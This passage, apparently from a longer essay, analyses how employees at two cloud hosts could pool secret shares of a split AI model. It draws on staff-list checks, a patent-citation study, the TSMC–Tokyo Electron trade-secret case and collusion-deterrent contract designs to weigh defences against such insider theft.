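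These methods require very few resources for lists of 50 people, but they have practical weaknesses. A host could leave someone off its list, or add a rival's engineers from LinkedIn to find out which of them have access. The lists have to include contractors and everyone who had temporary access during the epoch. A worker who uses a different false name at each host won't match, so the hosts would need to check identities carefully first, ideally in person. No pair of cloud providers seems to run such a comparison, but it looks practical for a model valuable enough to split.

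### Privacy and honest second jobs

About one in twenty American workers tell the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they have more than one job. They may teach evening classes, help in a family shop or work extra hours to pay off debts, and hardly any of this work involves their employer's secrets. Some want to test a business idea before giving up a salary, which is how many technology companies began. Ding's lawyers told the jury that he was doing this, and that being a bad employee is not a crime.

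The law partly protects people who work for two organisations at once. A 2019 European Union directive generally stops employers from forbidding outside work, but allows restrictions on objective grounds such as business confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Washington State bars employers from forbidding second jobs for workers who earn less than twice the state's minimum wage, also with exceptions for conflicts of interest. This may cover some datacentre guards, who can have physical access to the machines. California's rule against non-competes mostly protects people after they leave an employer. A state appeals court confirmed in 2020 that an employer can forbid current employees from competing with it.

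A host needs to ask its few dozen people with access to the share only whether they do any work, paid or unpaid, for another company that stores or runs other people's data. Someone who does could keep the second job and give up the access. The question doesn't cover evening classes or family shops, and it is specific enough that a person who answers falsely can't later claim to have misunderstood it. Monitoring every employee's bank records, keystrokes and spare time to find one person with two logins would not be worth the intrusion.

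## Former colleagues who stay in touch

When two old friends work at different hosts, one can read share *a* and the other share *b*, and they know each other well enough to ask for things. Comparing the hosts' staff lists would expose an engineer who works at both, but it would not reveal this friendship.

Two friends at different hosts need each other's help, unlike a mover, who can act alone. Either friend can refuse or call the security team. But few of the defences against movers affect them. Neither has left their host, so there is no account to close. Refreshing the shares doesn't help, because both friends can read their current shares on the same afternoon. Job changes still matter because they create many of these ties. An engineer who leaves host 1 for host 2 with no files and no working login can still contact former colleagues who have both.

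### Shop talk, favours and theft

Most former colleagues who stay in touch have only ordinary professional contact. They meet at conferences and talk about which network cards fail or how their employers schedule repairs. This spreads general knowledge and perhaps some details of a system's design, but hardly ever a customer's data.

Informal favours that bypass procedure are riskier. Suppose the two hosts' servers keep losing their connection, and an official request for help takes three days. An engineer at host 2 messages a former teammate at host 1, who sends over a crash file that evening. The file may contain part of share *a*, and the engineer at host 2 can already read the matching part of share *b*, so one person may now have both, though neither engineer meant any harm. Apple staff asked Chang Liu for this kind of favour after he had left.

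An agreement to steal is probably much rarer, because both people must accept the risk of prison. It is also the only one of these ties in which someone intends to combine the shares.

### Do firms learn from the people they lose?

Research on hiring mostly tracks the knowledge that engineers bring to their new employer. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, tested whether a chip company that loses an inventor then learns more from the company that hired the inventor. The inventor's skill leaves with them, so skill alone can't explain a gain at the old employer, but continuing contact with former colleagues could.

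They studied 154 semiconductor firms with about 42,000 patents. They counted a move whenever the same inventor appeared on two firms' patents, and found 450 moves between 1980 and 1994. For each pair of firms and each year, they counted how often the first firm's new patents cited the second's, and checked whether an inventor had gone from the first to the second in the previous five years. Their model controlled for alliances, hires in the opposite direction, similar technology and the previous year's citations.

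A firm that had lost an inventor to a distant firm cited that firm about 25% more. "Distant" meant outside the same metropolitan area or, for foreign firms, the same country. The model predicts the logarithm of citations, so its coefficients add up. The effect is 0.230 for a distant firm and

0.230 − 0.271 = −0.041

for a nearby one, which is too close to zero to count as an effect. The main result also held in two of three alternative models that allowed for fixed differences between pairs of firms, but was not significant in the third.

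Corredoira and Rosenkopf think this is because people at neighbouring firms already have so many ways to talk that one more former colleague adds little. This is a problem for a model owner who picks two of the clouds built around Seattle, such as AWS and Oracle. If the chip industry is any guide, stopping one engineer from moving between them would make little difference, because their staff already have other ties.

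The extra citations may come from conversations, or engineers may simply read a company's patents more closely once a respected colleague works there. Only conversation would be a channel between hosts. Corredoira and Rosenkopf don't claim to separate the two explanations, but they cite older accounts of engineers disclosing technical information to friends at competing firms, including one engineer who kept in touch with former collaborators by passing back information about his earlier work.

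As in the studies of hiring, patent citations are weak evidence about secrets, since anyone can cite a patent without speaking to its inventor. Patent examiners also add citations, though Corredoira and Rosenkopf argue that this adds noise without biasing the result. An engineer who passes on a password or a share leaves no trace in any patent. The study is decent evidence that firms learn from the places their former staff go, but it provides almost no evidence of how often those staff hand over secrets, and it covers inventors, not people who run servers.

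### The TSMC and Tokyo Electron case

A criminal case in Taiwan gives much more direct evidence of what former colleagues can do. Chen Li-ming was an engineer at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chip maker. He later joined the marketing division of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment. According to Taipei Times (2026), he repeatedly asked engineers still at TSMC for confidential information between late 2023 and the first half of 2025. He wanted to help his new employer win more orders for TSMC's most advanced production lines.

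Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft* describes the meetings, using the court's summary of the facts. In August 2023, Wu Ping-chun met Chen Li-ming in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, opened a file about the 2-nanometre process on a work laptop and let him photograph the screen. Ko Yi-ping did much the same at home in May 2025, using a remote connection. From May 2024, another employee, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password to open files about the 14-angstrom process, a generation beyond 2 nanometres, and sent pictures of them to Chen Li-ming.

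TSMC reported the matter to the authorities on July 8, 2025, almost two years after the meeting with Wu. It hasn't explained how it found out. In *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*, 章 (2026), a legal scholar who used to oversee trade-secret matters at Taiwan's intellectual property office, relays press reports that TSMC's monitoring software detected somebody clicking through pages at unnaturally regular intervals. Security cameras in a Starbucks then reportedly showed Chen Li-ming photographing a laptop screen page by page.

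The friends could also warn each other of an investigation. In a ruling that kept both Chens in custody, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (2026) noted that Chen Wei-chieh had been in touch with Chen Li-ming, learned of the investigation and promptly replaced his phone and work computer.

The court gave its verdict on April 27, 2026, under the National Security Act and other laws. According to a report carried by WOKV, Judge Chang Ming-huang said Chen Li-ming was believed to have used his relationships with former colleagues to get the secrets. Prosecutors had asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on July 30, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*.

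| Defendant | Employer at the time | Sentence | Position on July 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years | Final |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC | 6 years | Final |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC | 3 years | Final, no appeal |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC | 2 years | Final, no appeal |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 months, suspended, and a fine of NT$1 million, for destroying evidence | Appealing |

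The court also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million). It suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. After the first indictments, Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties.

### What carries over to cloud hosts

Chen Li-ming didn't need a TSMC login, because people with valid access opened the files for him. TSMC could have run his offboarding perfectly and still lost the files. He also had an ordinary reason to be in the building, because he worked for a supplier. Engineers at two hosts that run a protocol together would have equally ordinary reasons to meet.

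His method would not work on a large share. A screen with 5,000 hexadecimal digits shows 2,500 bytes, so an 8-terabyte share would take 3.2 billion photographs. A friend at host 1 would have to copy it over a network or onto disks, which would give the host a better chance of noticing. But a single photograph is enough to capture an administrator's password or a 32-byte seed.

The motive also differs. TSMC's files could help Tokyo Electron sell machines, but host 2 has no ordinary business use for host 1's share. Somebody would have to want the model itself or know a buyer.

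The most transferable part of this case is how readily colleagues agreed to supply material. Prosecutors found that a fourth TSMC employee, Liao, had done so, in addition to Wu, Ko and Chen Wei-chieh. 章 infers that Liao escaped charges by cooperating with the investigation. The number of other people Chen Li-ming asked is not public, so we can't calculate a success rate from these four. But they do suggest that two friends' willingness to steal shouldn't be treated as independent.

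An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose 50 people at each host can get access to its share, five of them used to work at the other host, and each of those five still knows four people there with access. That makes 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 ties. If one person in 1,000 is willing to steal a share, and willingness is independent, the chance that both friends in a given pair are willing is one in a million. Across 40 ties, that is about 1 in 25,000. If instead a willing person can persuade a friend one time in ten, the expected number of thieving pairs is

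40 × 2 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.008,

or about 1 in 125.

### Contracts that make collusion unprofitable

The usual commercial argument that firms won't collude is that they fear losing customers. Some cryptographers have tried to rely instead on a contract that makes it profitable to betray a fellow colluder. In the best-known design, from Dong and colleagues' *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), a client pays two clouds to do the same computation and compares their answers. The clouds could avoid the work by agreeing on a made-up answer, so each has to put down a deposit first.

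In simplified form, let w be the fee, c the cost of computing honestly, d the deposit and h the cost of a referee who redoes the work if the answers differ. If both clouds give the same made-up answer, each earns w. If one secretly computes the right answer instead, the referee finds the cheat, and the honest cloud receives the other's deposit minus the referee's cost. Betrayal pays better when

w − c + d − h > w, or d > c + h.

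If computing and refereeing cost $100 each, any deposit above $200 is enough. The clouds might respond with a side contract that punishes betrayal, so Dong and colleagues added another contract that rewards a cloud for secretly reporting the deal. They implemented the contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain that can hold and pay out deposits automatically.

This is a clever solution to the problem of false answers. To stop two employees from pooling shares, it would need four premises, and none of them holds up well:

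1. *The client can detect the collusion.* A made-up answer is wrong, and a referee can show it. Two people who copy both shares leave every answer correct. The checksums in Li and Zhang's two-server design have the same limit, since they detect altered results and not copied data.
2. *The colluder pays the penalty.* The deposit belongs to the firm. If an employee expects to gain G from the theft and has a probability π of suffering a personal punishment P, the theft looks worthwhile when G > πP. The deposit d doesn't appear in that calculation.
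3. *Each side cares only about its own payoff.* Dong and colleagues want the clouds to distrust each other. Old friends may not.
4. *If neither firm wants to collude, nobody will.* Wu and Ko didn't need TSMC's consent.

Newer schemes deal with secrets more directly. Under Mangipudi and colleagues' *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow*, agents who guard a message lose a deposit if they release it early. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) does more to solve the detection problem, because illegally reconstructing the secret produces a proof that one participant can use against another. That might tempt one of two thieving employees to report the other. But the host that holds the share is still the natural party to penalise, and the scheme protects a stored secret, not a model on which two hosts compute all day.

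Could the owner offer the reward to individuals instead? Suppose each friend would gain G from the theft, a reporter would get a bounty B, and the other would suffer a punishment worth P. If the reporter gives the friend's welfare a weight α, between 0 for a stranger and 1 for someone they value as much as themselves, reporting pays when

B > G + α(G + P).

If G is $100,000 and P is $1 million, a bounty just over $100,000 is enough to turn strangers against each other. At α = 0.5, the bounty has to exceed $650,000. A large bounty also gives two people a reason to stage a plot and split the money.

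Criminal law already offers something similar by treating people who cooperate more leniently, and this worked in Taiwan once the investigation had begun. Ko received a lighter sentence for helping to establish the facts, according to Domino Theory. Chen Li-ming named Chen Wei-chieh, and prosecutors asked the court to take this into account. But nobody seems to have reported the scheme before TSMC noticed it. A modest reward for reporting an approach, paid before any theft takes place, would cost less and wouldn't require anyone to betray a plan they had already joined.

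### Would a firm facing a penalty police its staff?

Defenders of these contracts can reply that a penalty on the firm still affects how its employees behave, because a host that stands to lose a large deposit will watch its administrators more closely, require two people for each login and dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. This is a fair reply, and Taiwan's law follows roughly the same theory. Taipei Times' *Taiwan charges Tokyo Electron in TSMC secrets theft case* (2025) reports that prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron Taiwan with failing to prevent the theft. 章 explains that prosecutors had no positive evidence that the company took part, but its rules contained only general warnings and no specific preventive measures.

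How much policing a penalty buys depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose there is a 1% chance that staff will steal a share during the contract and a 10% chance that anyone will find out (both invented figures). A $50 million deposit then gives the host an expected loss of

0.01 × 0.10 × $50 million = $50,000,

which would pay for only a few months of one security engineer's time. To justify spending $1 million, the deposit would have to be $1 billion. Damage to the host's reputation adds to the penalty, but it also depends on somebody finding out.

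The Taiwanese case only partly supports the reply. Companies there have faced fines for employees' trade-secret thefts since 2013, yet Chen Li-ming's requests went on for almost two years. Still, the prosecution may well have made other suppliers more careful, and Tokyo Electron replaced senior managers at the subsidiary.

A penalty can also give people a reason to hide a theft. According to prosecutors, Lu deleted files that Chen Li-ming had uploaded after learning that TSMC had discovered the leak. A host that would lose its deposit by reporting a theft might also be tempted to delete evidence. Taiwan's law reduces this problem a little by exempting a company whose management did its utmost to prevent the crime. Prosecutors also sought a fairly low fine of NT$25 million on their second set of charges because the company had cooperated. A model owner could copy both ideas by reducing the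 penalty for a host that reports a theft itself and can show what precautions it took.

### What the same contacts are good for

Cutting these ties would also make the hosts less safe. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that could let a program read memory it should not have been able to access. The largest cloud providers had known for months, but many smaller ones had not. TechCrunch reported at the time that several smaller companies set up a shared chat channel and compared fixes. Such cooperation between competitors helps protect the owner of a split model, because a flaw like these on an unpatched server might expose a share of the model to another customer.

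Informal contact also helps to expose dishonest staff, as it did with Soham Parekh. During an attack on both providers, an engineer who can call a trusted former colleague may learn within minutes which login the intruder is using, while a formal request might take a day. Formal channels exist, such as FIRST, a worldwide association of security response teams, but people tend to answer faster when they know who is asking.

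A ban on contact would therefore do more harm than good, and it would be almost impossible to enforce. The owner can instead ask the hosts to remove shares from crash files before anyone sends them, and to log every exchange of technical files between the two companies, including those done as favours. The hosts can also give the job of sharing warnings to security staff who have no access to either share, so there is no need to limit those people's friendships at the other host.
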